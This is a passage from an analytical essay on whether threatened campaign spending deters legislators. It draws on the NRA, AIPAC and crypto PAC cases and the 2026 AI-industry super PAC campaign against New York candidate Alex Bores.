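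The change was larger among members who got a greater share of their funds from the top 1% of donors. To check whether the money was the cause, Babenko and colleagues used the deaths of large donors, which reduce a member's funds for reasons unrelated to her votes, and the link remained. This is strong evidence that money affects how members vote, but it mainly concerns money that helps them. If a donor frightened the whole House, his death would relieve the members he had funded and those he hadn't equally, so comparing the two groups would not detect the effect of that fear.

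*The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections* (Cox 2024), discussed above, separates the positions candidates take from who wins. In its model of congressional races, incumbents choose their positions first, knowing that committees will spend money in response. Cox estimated how elections would have gone without super PACs and found that super PACs pushed Democratic incumbents towards the center. Opposing super PACs influenced a candidate's positions more than those on the candidate's own side, as one would expect if fear of opposition spending affects candidates more than gratitude for support.

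Counter-spending kept these effects small. When Cox simulated a ban that applied to only one party, the effects became lopsided, so candidates are right to worry about being outspent. These results depend on the model's assumptions. They also describe positions on a general political scale, not votes on a particular bill, and a threat over AI could leave a member's general position unchanged even if it changed their vote on an AI bill.

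### A test that would isolate deterrence

A better test would measure the effect of threatened spending rather than actual spending. Researchers would follow the same legislators before and after Leading the Future's launch in August 2025, so that any change in votes could not come from new members replacing old ones. They would compare legislators who were about to face a primary with those who were not.

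Members facing a primary may become more cautious about everything, so the researchers would also need bills on subjects that the AI industry doesn't care about. These invented figures show how the calculation would work:

| Share of members sponsoring a bill | Before the threat | After the threat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, primary coming | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| AI safety, no primary coming | 20% | 18% | −2 points |
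| Other subjects, primary coming | 30% | 29% | −1 point |
| Other subjects, no primary coming | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

Sponsorship of AI safety bills fell by 6 percentage points more among members with an upcoming primary than among other members. On other subjects, it fell by 1 point more. The estimated effect of the threat is the difference, a 5-point drop in sponsorship.

Researchers would have to group legislators by their electoral situation before the threat, because some might retire to avoid an attack. State senates are useful for such a study because in many of them only some members face election in a given year. Texas senators draw lots after redistricting to decide who serves a shorter first term, which is close to a randomized experiment, although the senate has only 31 members.

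Small samples are a serious problem for this kind of study. Suppose 10% of unthreatened members would sponsor an AI bill and the threat of opposition spending reduces this to 7%. A simple comparison would need about 1,350 members in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Congress is far too small, so researchers would have to combine many state legislatures. Comparing two votes on the same issue can also help separate the influence of money from prior agreement. Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian did this with votes on sugar subsidies in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives*.

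Even this design would probably underestimate deterrence. If fear keeps a member from writing an AI bill, her retiring colleague has no bill to co-sponsor, and both appear to have lost interest equally. Backlash could also hide deterrence if the attacks encouraged as many members as they scared. Counting the AI bills introduced in each state would reveal some of the decline, but comparing the network's first four target states with the rest would not be a fair test. The network presumably chose New York and California partly because their legislators were already writing AI laws.

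## Earlier campaigns: guns, Israel and cryptocurrency

Nobody yet has enough data on AI bills to run such a test. But interest groups have targeted legislators before to deter their colleagues, and enough time has passed to see how those colleagues reacted. The three best-known campaigns concerned guns, Israel and cryptocurrency.

### The gun lobby after 1994

In September 1994 President Bill Clinton signed a crime bill that included the assault weapons ban, a ten-year ban on many semi-automatic rifles. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun owners' lobby, spent a few million dollars on that year's elections and campaigned against Democrats who had voted for the bill. In November the Democrats lost 54 House seats and the majority they had held for 40 years. The losers included the Speaker, Tom Foley, and Jack Brooks of Texas, who chaired the Judiciary Committee. Brooks had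 supported the NRA for years and had fought the ban, but he voted for the crime bill that contained it.

In his memoir *My Life* (2004), Clinton wrote that the NRA claimed to have beaten 19 of the 24 members of Congress on its hit list, and he credited the group with making the Republican Newt Gingrich Speaker. Many other Democrats came to believe this too.

They may have been wrong. Republicans won 230 seats, 12 more than they needed for a majority, so the NRA decided control of the House only if it decided at least 13 races. Nineteen would be enough, but in such a terrible year for Democrats, most of the vulnerable ones on any group's list would have lost whatever the group did. Voters were also angry about Clinton's 1993 tax increase and his failed health care plan, and the South had been moving towards the Republicans for decades. The political scientists Kenny, McBurnett and Bordua found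 that the NRA's support helped Republican challengers in the 1994 congressional elections but had much less effect in 1996. In *The Myth of NRA Dominance* (2012), the liberal writer Paul Waldman concluded that in elections from 2004 to 2010 the group's money had no demonstrable effect and its endorsement almost none.

Democrats still grew cautious about guns after Al Gore lost the 2000 presidential election, including his home state of Tennessee. Many in the party blamed his support for gun control, and its candidates began to say less about the issue. Congress let the assault weapons ban expire in 2004. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, a bill to extend background checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed, although about nine in ten Americans supported such checks in polls. Four of the senators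 who opposed it were Democrats from states that Barack Obama had lost.

Those four may have judged their own voters correctly. Many gun owners in Montana or Alaska vote on guns alone, and would do so even if the NRA spent nothing. But if the studies are right, many legislators elsewhere overestimated d, the damage an attack would do to them, for most of two decades. A mistake like this can last a long time because a Democrat who avoids gun bills and wins never finds out what would have happened if she had sponsored one.

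The NRA's reputation weakened only after well-funded opponents organized against it. After the Sandy Hook shooting, the former congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords and the billionaire Michael Bloomberg built rival groups, and in the 2018 midterms gun control groups outspent gun rights groups. Democrats won the House that year, and many of their candidates campaigned openly for stricter gun laws. Meanwhile, the NRA faced mounting lawsuits over its leaders' spending. In 2022 Congress passed its first major gun law in almost 30 years, with votes from 15 Republican senators.

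### Pro-Israel money in Democratic primaries

The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC) lobbied Congress for decades before it set up a super PAC, the United Democracy Project (UDP), for the 2022 elections. UDP spent more than $20 million that year, mostly in Democratic primaries. It helped defeat Donna Edwards, a former congresswoman from Maryland, and Andy Levin, a sitting congressman from Michigan, but failed to defeat Summer Lee in Pennsylvania. Most of its ads did not mention Israel.

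In 2024 UDP opposed two left-wing incumbents who were among Israel's harshest critics in the House. It spent $9.87 million against Jamaal Bowman of New York and $5.24 million against Cori Bush of Missouri, according to *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025). Both lost their primaries.

The money explains Bush's defeat more convincingly than Bowman's. She lost by less than six percentage points, so she would have won if about three in every 100 voters had switched to her from her opponent. The primary experiments described above found an average effect of 4.5 points, though with a very wide margin of error. Bowman lost by about 17 points to George Latimer, a popular county executive. Bowman had also pleaded guilty to setting off a false fire alarm in a House office building, while Bush was under federal investigation over her campaign's payments for security.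 Both had voted against President Biden's infrastructure law, so their opponents could run ads against them on a subject unrelated to Israel.

If the two defeats frightened other Democrats, any effect on Senate votes was brief. In November 2024, no more than 19 members of the Democratic caucus voted for any of several resolutions to block arms sales to Israel. In July 2025, 27 voted for one. Democratic voters had turned sharply against Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza, so senators had more to gain from opposing the sales. That gain is B in the decision rule, and it can become larger than the threat. Fear may have had more effect on members who said nothing about Gaza, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal, since silence leaves no record and few politicians will explain it.

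By 2026, AIPAC's name had become a liability. In a special primary in New Jersey that February, UDP spent more than $2 million attacking Tom Malinowski, a former congressman who was broadly friendly to Israel but open to conditions on aid. Analilia Mejia, who was far more critical of Israel, won narrowly. Galasso and colleagues found the same risk in their experiments, where an attack helped a third candidate. In the Illinois primaries a month later, reporters linked AIPAC to new committees with names such as Elect Chicago Women. Hiding the sponsor avoids some of the backlash, but it also weakens the threat unless politicians can identify the sponsor when voters can't.

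The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that hundreds of candidates were still taking donations from AIPAC in October. Maia Hibbett, the outlet's managing editor, said AIPAC's candidates were still winning "more often than not".

### Fairshake's first targets

The crypto industry's campaign is the most relevant to AI because Leading the Future copied its method and employs its spokesman, Josh Vlasto. The two campaigns also share a main donor, Andreessen Horowitz. White's *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* reports that the firm gave crypto PACs about $47 million for the 2024 elections and roughly $25 million more by early 2026.

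Fairshake registered as a super PAC in 2023, the year after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud that left the industry with few political allies in Washington. The FactCheck.org profile *Fairshake* lists the PAC's largest backers as Andreessen Horowitz, the exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple. Fairshake works through two affiliates: Protect Progress, which supports Democrats, and Defend American Jobs, which mainly supports Republicans.

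Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running in California's Senate primary in March 2024. Three weeks before the vote, a staffer texted her that Fairshake was about to spend around $10 million against her. Porter had taken years to raise $30 million for her entire campaign. In The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Influence Game* (2024), she recalled thinking, "What the heck is Fairshake?" Mueller writes that she strongly supported financial regulation but had taken no real position on crypto. According to FactCheck.org, Fairshake reportedly feared that she would become an ally of Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known critic in the Senate.

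Porter came third with about 15% of the vote. In California the top two candidates advance regardless of party, and the Republican Steve Garvey took second place with almost 32%. The ads would have changed the result only if they had lowered her share by some 16 points in three weeks, far more than the experiments suggest is possible. Adam Schiff, the Democrat who finished first, had also run ads that raised Garvey's profile among Republicans. Porter would very probably have lost without the attack ads, but other politicians saw her lose after a $10 million campaign against her.

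Fairshake's choice of Porter also made it unclear what would provoke an attack. If it attacked only critics of crypto, politicians could protect themselves by keeping quiet, but when it attacks somebody with no record on crypto, they may decide that they have to show active support. They could do this through Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group backed by Coinbase that grades politicians from A to F. According to Mueller, the group introduced a standard survey in 2024 because people were confused about how the industry chose its targets.

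### Ohio in 2024

Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, was a clearer target. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had criticized crypto for years. The Intercept's *Crypto Billionaires Could Flip the Senate to the GOP* quotes him saying in 2021 that crypto markets had the faults of the banking system with "even less accountability, and no rules at all". Defend American Jobs spent about $40 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, four times what the industry spent in any other Senate race that year. The Associated Press's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies* reports that the industry's ads rarely mentioned cryptocurrency and mostly promoted its favored candidates.

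Brown lost by 3.6 points. If two voters in every 100 had switched from Moreno to him, he would have kept his seat, so $40 million of advertising could have been decisive. But Donald Trump won Ohio by 11.2 points on the same day, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate. It is hard to say how much better he would have done without the ads.

In June 2024 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that nobody would take crypto voters seriously until candidates learned that it was "bad politics to be anti-crypto". After Sherrod Brown's defeat, he wrote that Washington had learned that opposing crypto was "a good way to end your career". At an industry conference in August 2025, Tim Scott, the Republican who by then chaired the Banking Committee, thanked the audience for "getting rid of Sherrod Brown".

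Scott gave the industry too much credit, because Republicans won the Senate 53 to 47 and he would have replaced Brown as chairman even if Brown had won. The industry gained at most one more friendly vote from the Ohio race itself, plus whatever fear the result caused. One crypto advocate told Mueller that Fairshake chose its races "to build up this kind of mystique".

### How House Democrats voted

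If Brown's defeat frightened Democrats, we would expect more of them to have voted for crypto bills afterwards. The House voted on three major crypto bills in 2024 and 2025. FIT21 and the Clarity Act both set rules for crypto markets and gave most of their oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small agency that the industry preferred. The GENIUS Act covers only stablecoins. The counts below come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 22, 2024* (2024) and *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 17, 2025* (2025).

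| Bill | Democrats for | Democrats against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT21, May 2024 | 71 | 133 | 35% |
| GENIUS Act, July 2025 | 102 | 110 | 48% |
| Clarity Act, July 2025 | 78 | 134 | 37% |

The share of Democrats who supported the Clarity Act was only two percentage points higher than the share who had supported FIT21, a similar bill. Some of that rise could come from new members whom Fairshake had helped to elect between the two votes, rather than from legislators changing their minds. GENIUS received 102 Democratic votes, compared with 71 for FIT21, but it was a narrower bill that skeptics could accept more easily, so the difference does not show that the Ohio race changed 31 legislators' minds.

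The comparison misses any deterrence that had already happened by May 2024. Porter had lost two months before the FIT21 vote, and Fairshake had raised over $90 million by the end of February. Some of the 71 may already have been acting out of fear. To measure that, researchers would need a vote on a similar bill from before Fairshake existed.

Fairshake timed its announcements as if it expected them to affect the 2025 votes. Two days before those votes, it said that it and its affiliates had $141 million for the midterms, according to Axios' *House passes sweeping crypto market structure bill* (2025). Vlasto promised an "aggressive, targeted strategy". The day before that announcement, the Cedar Innovation Foundation, a nonprofit that also employs Vlasto, had called Clarity the most important vote of that Congress. Common Dreams repeats an argument, first reported by The Lever, that Democrats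 could "not afford to alienate a very vocal and wealthy group of donors".

A few politicians noticeably changed their positions. Chris Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat, voted against two pro-crypto bills in 2024. He then ran for the Senate, and Stand With Crypto raised his grade from F to A within eight months, Axios' *GOP to crypto* reports. Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, said in 2017 that criminals accounted for 98% of Bitcoin's use, but he supported crypto by the time of his 2024 Senate campaign. Fairshake's network still spent $10 million on his Democratic opponent, Elissa Slotkin. Rogers remarked that an upgrade from F to A seemed to cost $3 million, according to White. Both men may have hoped for the industry's money as much as they feared it, or they may have honestly changed their minds.

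### Other reasons for the industry's success

Crypto also gained a friendly president. Trump promised to make the United States the "crypto capital of the world", and his appointees dropped financial regulators' strict approach under Joe Biden. This largely explains why Republicans voted almost unanimously for the Clarity Act. But Trump probably reduced Democratic support, because his family owned a large stake in a crypto company that had issued its own stablecoin. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, said in Roll Call's *House passes three crypto bills with varying Democratic support* (2025) that he "really intended to be a 'yes'" on Clarity. He voted no mainly because Republicans refused to add strong conflict-of-interest rules. Without Trump's business interests, Democratic support might have risen by more than two points, and fear might have accounted for a larger share of the rise.

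The effects of lobbying and voter opinion are harder to separate from the effect of the spending threat. The industry spent heavily on both lobbying and elections, and a member who met its lobbyists also knew about its super PAC. In the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism* (2026), Slotkin said that she did not "owe anyone a vote on anything" but did owe the industry an effort to understand it. Armstrong credits voters who own crypto. A Gallup poll cited by the Associated Press found that about a quarter of men under 50 own it, but a Pew poll found that 55% of all adults consider it very risky. A politician could therefore find voters on either side, and few were likely to base their vote on the issue.

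Fairshake may also have seemed more powerful than it was because it joined races that others were already winning. Mueller found that 61 of the 65 congressional races where Fairshake's network spent in 2024 also had money from AIPAC, its super PAC (UDP) or its employees. UDP began spending against Bowman on May 13, and Fairshake added $2.08 million a month later, less than two weeks before the primary. In Bush's race, UDP started in late May and Fairshake in late July. A person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that it was "pretty much just drafting off of" AIPAC. A Fairshake spokesperson denied this and said the group chose candidates based only on their crypto positions.

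Chance could account for most of the overlap between Fairshake and AIPAC in 61 of 65 races. AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates that year, enough to cover about three-quarters of all House and Senate races, so about 50 would have overlapped if Fairshake had picked its 65 at random. Fairshake's late spending against Bowman and Bush is more suspicious, because it let the group claim some credit for two famous defeats for about $3.5 million. The overlap does not explain the Ohio race, where AIPAC spent nothing against Brown.

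Fairshake also supported many candidates who were almost certain to win. White (2026) notes in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that 82% of the candidates Stand With Crypto endorsed in 2024 had at least a 75% chance of winning. A high success rate among such candidates is weak evidence that money wins elections, but a busy legislator may not check how safe the winners were.

### The Senate calls the bluff

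In May 2025 the GENIUS Act failed its first vote in the Senate. Ruben Gallego of Arizona voted against it even though crypto super PACs had supported him with $10 million a few months earlier, according to White, in *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate*. The following month, 18 Democrats helped the bill pass its main procedural vote by 68 to 30, Fortune (2025) reported.

The Clarity Act reached the same stage in September 2026. By then the industry had a bigger budget and the midterms were seven weeks away, so the threat should have been at its strongest. Semafor's *Crypto, and its cash, gets snarled in the Senate* reports that Stand With Crypto announced it would count the vote in its grades. The bill needed 60 votes and got 49. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that every Democrat and four Republicans voted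 no, one of them for procedural reasons.

Davis-Diver (2026) writes in *The Big Crypto Whiff* that the industry had regularly threatened a repeat of Ohio. Despite the threats, Jon Ossoff, a Democrat seeking re-election in closely divided Georgia, voted no. So did Susan Collins, a Republican in a tight race in Maine, and two others who worried about lending by community banks. Davis-Diver is hostile to the industry, but her account of who voted no is not in dispute.

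Eighteen Democrats supported one crypto bill in June 2025, but none supported another, Clarity, 15 months later. Clarity was the more ambitious bill, and NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that opponents thought its rules were far too lenient. Trump had also become much less popular, and a Democrat who voted for a bill that helped Trump's family's business risked angering her own voters. Voting together also protected the Democrats, because Fairshake could not punish all of them, especially as most were not on the ballot that year.

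### Brown returns

When Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026, in a special election for Ohio's other seat, his tone on the industry had changed. "Cryptocurrency is a part of America's economy," he said, and his campaign promised that he would "keep an open mind". He would not say whether he still opposed the industry's bills. This is an unusually clear case of deterrence, but it concerns his statements rather than his votes, and Brown had been the target of the first attack rather than a legislator who saw it happen to someone else.

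For months it looked as if the change might have worked. Fairshake had announced its plans against Brown in March 2024, but in mid-May 2026 it still would not say whether it would oppose him that year. Axios reported that Republicans were furious and that some suspected the industry was preparing for a Democratic Senate. Another pro-crypto super PAC, Sentinel Action Fund, and its sister group had already put $8 million into the race against him.

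Fairshake then campaigned against Sherrod Brown. In mid-October, *The crypto crowd thinks they can buy this Senate seat* (Brown, 2026) reported that the group had announced $30 million in ads a few weeks before and had just added $15 million. By October 22 its total had passed $55 million, according to *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown* (Political Wire, 2026). Crypto PACs eventually spent over $40 million to support the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $24 million to oppose Sherrod Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

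Fairshake may have attacked Brown because it concluded from the Clarity vote that a Democratic Senate would never pass its bill, whatever he said. Another possible reason, based on Fox and Rothenberg's model, is that everyone already knew what Brown thought of crypto, so the group learned little from his softer tone. The attack showed other critics that softening their tone might not protect them, which could weaken future threats, since a threat works only if giving in brings safety. It also freed Brown to fight back. He told supporters that the industry wanted him out because "I won't let them write their own rules", and cited its ads in asking for $2.5 million in donations by midnight.

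Brown beat Jon Husted in the Ohio Senate race. When CNN projected the result, he led by 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the estimated vote counted (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). The Associated Press also called the race for Brown (Jackson, 2026, *Democrat Sherrod Brown defeats GOP's Jon Husted in Ohio Senate race*).

Neither Brown's defeat nor his later victory proves whether such attacks work. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Newsweek before the vote that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity. Total advertising in the race passed $500 million, so crypto's share was about an eighth. The ads could have taken a point or two from Brown in both years, with the national mood determining whether that was enough to defeat him.

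The industry did better elsewhere. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, report that Fairshake's side had won 29 of 34 races by the next day, with several still undecided. Those wins included Nebraska's Senate race, where the network spent at least $13.5 million to defeat Dan Osborn, an independent. But its side had won only three of the six House races where it spent $1 million or more. It also spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and she won both the primary and the seat.

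White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress depends on fear, and that lawmakers now "have a lot less reason to be" scared. That is probably true of Democrats who can raise money nationally, as Sherrod Brown did. A little-known House member might reasonably still be afraid, because she may not be able to raise money that way and 2028 may not be as good a year for her party. The votes of the Congress that meets in January 2027 will be better evidence than the election results of whether lawmakers are still afraid.

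### How AI differs

Most voters never thought much about crypto, so the industry's ads could attack a candidate on any subject without starting an argument about crypto, and members who supported its bills had few angry constituents to face. Werner found the same pattern with antitakeover laws, where business did best on specialized subjects. The details of an AI safety law are just as obscure, but data centers, lost jobs and children's chatbots have made AI itself a subject that candidates have to talk about. Matt Sledge of The Intercept called the change in public opinion over the past year "startling" and said that general election candidates were trying to look like the more pro-regulation choice on AI.

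Voters' opinions also put the AI industry in a weaker position than the gun lobby. The NRA had millions of members, and many of them would vote against a legislator over a single gun bill. Armstrong said of opposition to crypto that "there is no constituency for that". The AI industry has far more users than crypto, but there is little sign that they will vote out a legislator for making AI developers publish safety plans. Without such voters, a network like Leading the Future depends on money alone, and its ads have to focus on issues other than AI regulation.

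Organized money on the other side also arrived much faster in the AI fight than in the gun and crypto campaigns. Gun control groups took about two decades after 1994 to match the NRA's spending. Porter had three weeks to respond to Fairshake, and no super PAC existed to defend critics of crypto. Public First appeared within months of Leading the Future. Crypto money has also gone to both sides of the AI fight. Chris Larsen, a former chief executive of Ripple, has funded a super PAC that, according to White, focuses mainly on AI regulation.

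Fairshake's spending in Ohio was heaviest in the last weeks of the campaign. By contrast, the two leading AI networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October. According to The Intercept, they were probably responding to public backlash, as AIPAC had. They may also have preferred primaries because the same money has more effect there, or run short of races where AI policy was at stake. A legislator who fears Leading the Future therefore has most reason to worry about her primary, where fewer people vote and public opinion on AI protects her least.

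## The campaign against Alex Bores in New York, 2025–2026

Leading the Future tried hard to defeat only one candidate, Alex Bores, who was running in that kind of primary in New York's 12th district. The network spent about $8 million against him, and rival groups spent more than twice as much to help him. On June 23, 2026, he lost the Democratic nomination by four percentage points to Micah Lasher, another state legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

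### The first target

Bores has represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the State Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to governments. He was the RAISE Act's lead sponsor and got it through the legislature in June 2025. When Jerry Nadler, the area's longtime congressman, decided to retire, Bores ran to succeed him. So did Lasher, who had once worked for Nadler, and two better-known candidates: Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican known for criticizing Donald Trump.

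Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, while Governor Hochul was still deciding what to do with the act. The network's leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025).

Bores replied that if the donors were "scared of people who understand their business regulating their business", they were giving themselves away, Common Dreams reported. According to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*, he also used the announcement to ask for donations. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that opposes big tech companies, congratulated him the same day and said the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety. His allies predicted a backlash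 before the network had run any ads, and they had an obvious interest in other politicians believing that prediction.

### Palantir and immigration

In an interview for *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, Bores said he expected the ads to have little to do with AI policy. But the first ad attacked his stance on AI regulation, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. The second was about Palantir, which has a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Bores had worked at Palantir while that contract was running. He told City & State that he never worked on the ICE contract, and that he had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on.

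The complaint was strange coming from Leading the Future, since Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of its first backers. But it made sense as a tactic in a Manhattan Democratic primary, where many voters are angry about deportations and few would oppose a candidate for sponsoring an AI safety law.

According to Bores's campaign, later ads and mailings accused him of secretly working for the AI industry. An article carried by The Verge Today quoted Vlasto calling Bores "bought and sold by Anthropic", its investors and others. The money that came in to defend Bores made these charges easier to believe.

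Because of this choice of subject, the damage to other legislators would depend partly on what a researcher could find in their past. A former schoolteacher with an uncontroversial voting record would give the network less to attack than Bores did.

### How the money arrived

Public First's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the race in February with $450,000. The attackers had already spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that the attackers had spent $1.95 million by early March, compared with about $600,000 from Public First.

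Other donors then joined in. Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire, created a super PAC called You Can Push Back. The Verge Today describes a Politico investigation that found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favor of Bores. The investigation also found evidence linking the accounts to Larsen's group, which declined to comment. A smaller committee, Dream NYC, had raised $402,510 by the end of March, $290,000 of it from one Anthropic employee, according to Transformer's *Dream NYC* (2026).

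By June 4, spending in support of Bores had overtaken spending against him, at $5.50 million to $4.17 million, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. Most of the spending came later. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows $3.90 million spent supporting Bores by June 5. The PAC eventually reported between $13 million and $15 million, so it spent at least $9 million in the last 18 days. Leading the Future had much less left to spend. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) puts its running total at $6.47 million on June 8, about four-fifths of its final total.

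### Reconciling the totals

Almost everyone agrees on how much the attack cost. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), part of a tracker built on FEC filings, puts it at $8.16 million, less than the $10 million the network had pledged. The filings are less clear about where the money went. They list payments to a production company in Nevada, and Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained in May that Think Big was routing nearly all its payments through shell companies that hid the real recipients.

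Published figures for the support Bores received range from $12 million to over $19 million, mainly because some cover only Public First's network while others include every committee that backed him. The highest figure comes from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which cites FEC data. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gave a figure of $13 million on the night of the primary, and Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) gives a later count.

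| Spending for Bores | Committees included | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $12 million | Public First's network | Politico, days after the primary |
| About $13 million | Public First's network | NOTUS, primary night |
| $15.03 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Transformer, December 1 |
| Over $18 million | All pro-Bores super PACs | Politico, days after the primary |
| $19.26 million | All pro-Bores super PACs | AInauten |

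Sledge found in late October that the two main networks had spent a combined $21.3 million on Bores, which leaves about $13.1 million for Public First's side, $1.9 million less than Transformer's figure. Late filings are unlikely to explain the difference four months after the vote, and double counting is more plausible. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* (2026) lists four purchases of digital ads by Jobs and Democracy PAC on June 15 for $294,142 each, and two more on June 17. These may be separate purchases, or some may be the same purchase reported again in a later filing.

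These totals leave out $10 million that, according to NOTUS, a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to promote Lasher. With Leading the Future's $8.2 million, that makes about $18.2 million spent to help Lasher or hurt Bores, nearly as much as the $19.3 million spent to help Bores. So although the AI safety groups outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, Bores had hardly any advantage in outside money over his main opponent.

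### The result

The final count was:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

Bores lost to Lasher by 4,303 votes. He would have won if 2,152 Lasher voters, 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. Lasher won comfortably on the Upper West Side, his home area, and did surprisingly well on the Upper East Side, which Bores represents in Albany. Bores did best in the parts of the district with younger residents.

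He told his supporters that the example set that night was "very much not the one they intended", according to The Information. Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national AI framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

### Did the ads cost him the seat?

The ads could have changed the result, since Lasher won by only 4 points. The experiments on primary voters described above found an average effect of 4.5 points, and the most precise of them, on mail, found 1.4. If the ads took 4.5 points from Bores, he would have won without them, whoever gained those votes. If they took 1.4 points and all of those votes went to Lasher, Bores would still have lost without the ads, by 1.2 points.

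Other politicians may not care which of these happened. They saw a network announce that it would punish Bores for sponsoring a law and spend $76 per vote cast in his primary, and then saw him lose. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress said such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". As he described it, Leading the Future is signaling that it will target anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First is signaling that it will support them.

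Lasher's treatment fits the first of those signals. He had also put his name on the RAISE Act, and the network did nothing to stop him. The network therefore wasted its money if it wanted to keep the act's supporters out of Congress, but making an example of Bores, who wrote the act, was enough if it wanted to make legislators reluctant to write such bills.

### Did the attacks help him?

In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash with lifting Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

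The polls show a large rise in support for Bores, but they are inconsistent. In late February and early March, polls for Leading the Future and Conway's campaign each put him at 11%, while Public First's put him in first place with 20%. Both AI networks had a reason to publish good news for their own side, so the best comparison is between polls from the same firm.

| Pollster and dates, 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
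|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, February 25 to March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| GQR, May 12–14 | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Hart Research, March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| Hart Research, May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| Emerson College, May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Result, June 23 | 35% | 39% | 11% |

Bores gained 15 points in the GQR polls and 2 in the Hart polls. Lasher, whom nobody in the AI industry was attacking, gained 12 and 6. Some of both men's gains came from undecided voters, and some probably came from supporters of Schlossberg, whose campaign was disorganized. A backlash against the AI industry could explain Bores's rise but not Lasher's, which was about as large.

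The timing also somewhat weakens Calvin's argument. A poll in early February, nearly three months after the announcement, still had Bores at 9%. If the attack made him famous, it did so slowly among the people who could vote for him.

The campaign against Bores had a faster effect on donors. City & State (2026) found in February that only 16% of the donations to Bores came from Manhattan, and that much of his money came from the tech world and the West Coast. His campaign had just held a fundraiser in San Francisco, which its spokesperson defended by saying that "the worst people in America are spending $10 million against Alex". Employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta gave him about $357,000, according to Transformer, or roughly a tenth of what he had raised by early June. That included $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was helping to fund the campaign against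 him.

But by June 3 Bores had raised $3.7 million in total, less than Schlossberg's $3.9 million and Conway's $6.6 million. Lasher, who won, raised $2.6 million. Bores's work on AI would have attracted some of the same donors even without the attack, so the attack can explain only part of his fundraising lead over Lasher.

Some of the strongest support for the backlash argument came from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI. He wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, Politico reported. He pointed out that Lasher, who won, supports a moratorium on building data centers and Bores does not, so Lasher could be worse for the industry. Ball's criticism of the network's strategy does not show that the ads won Bores any votes.

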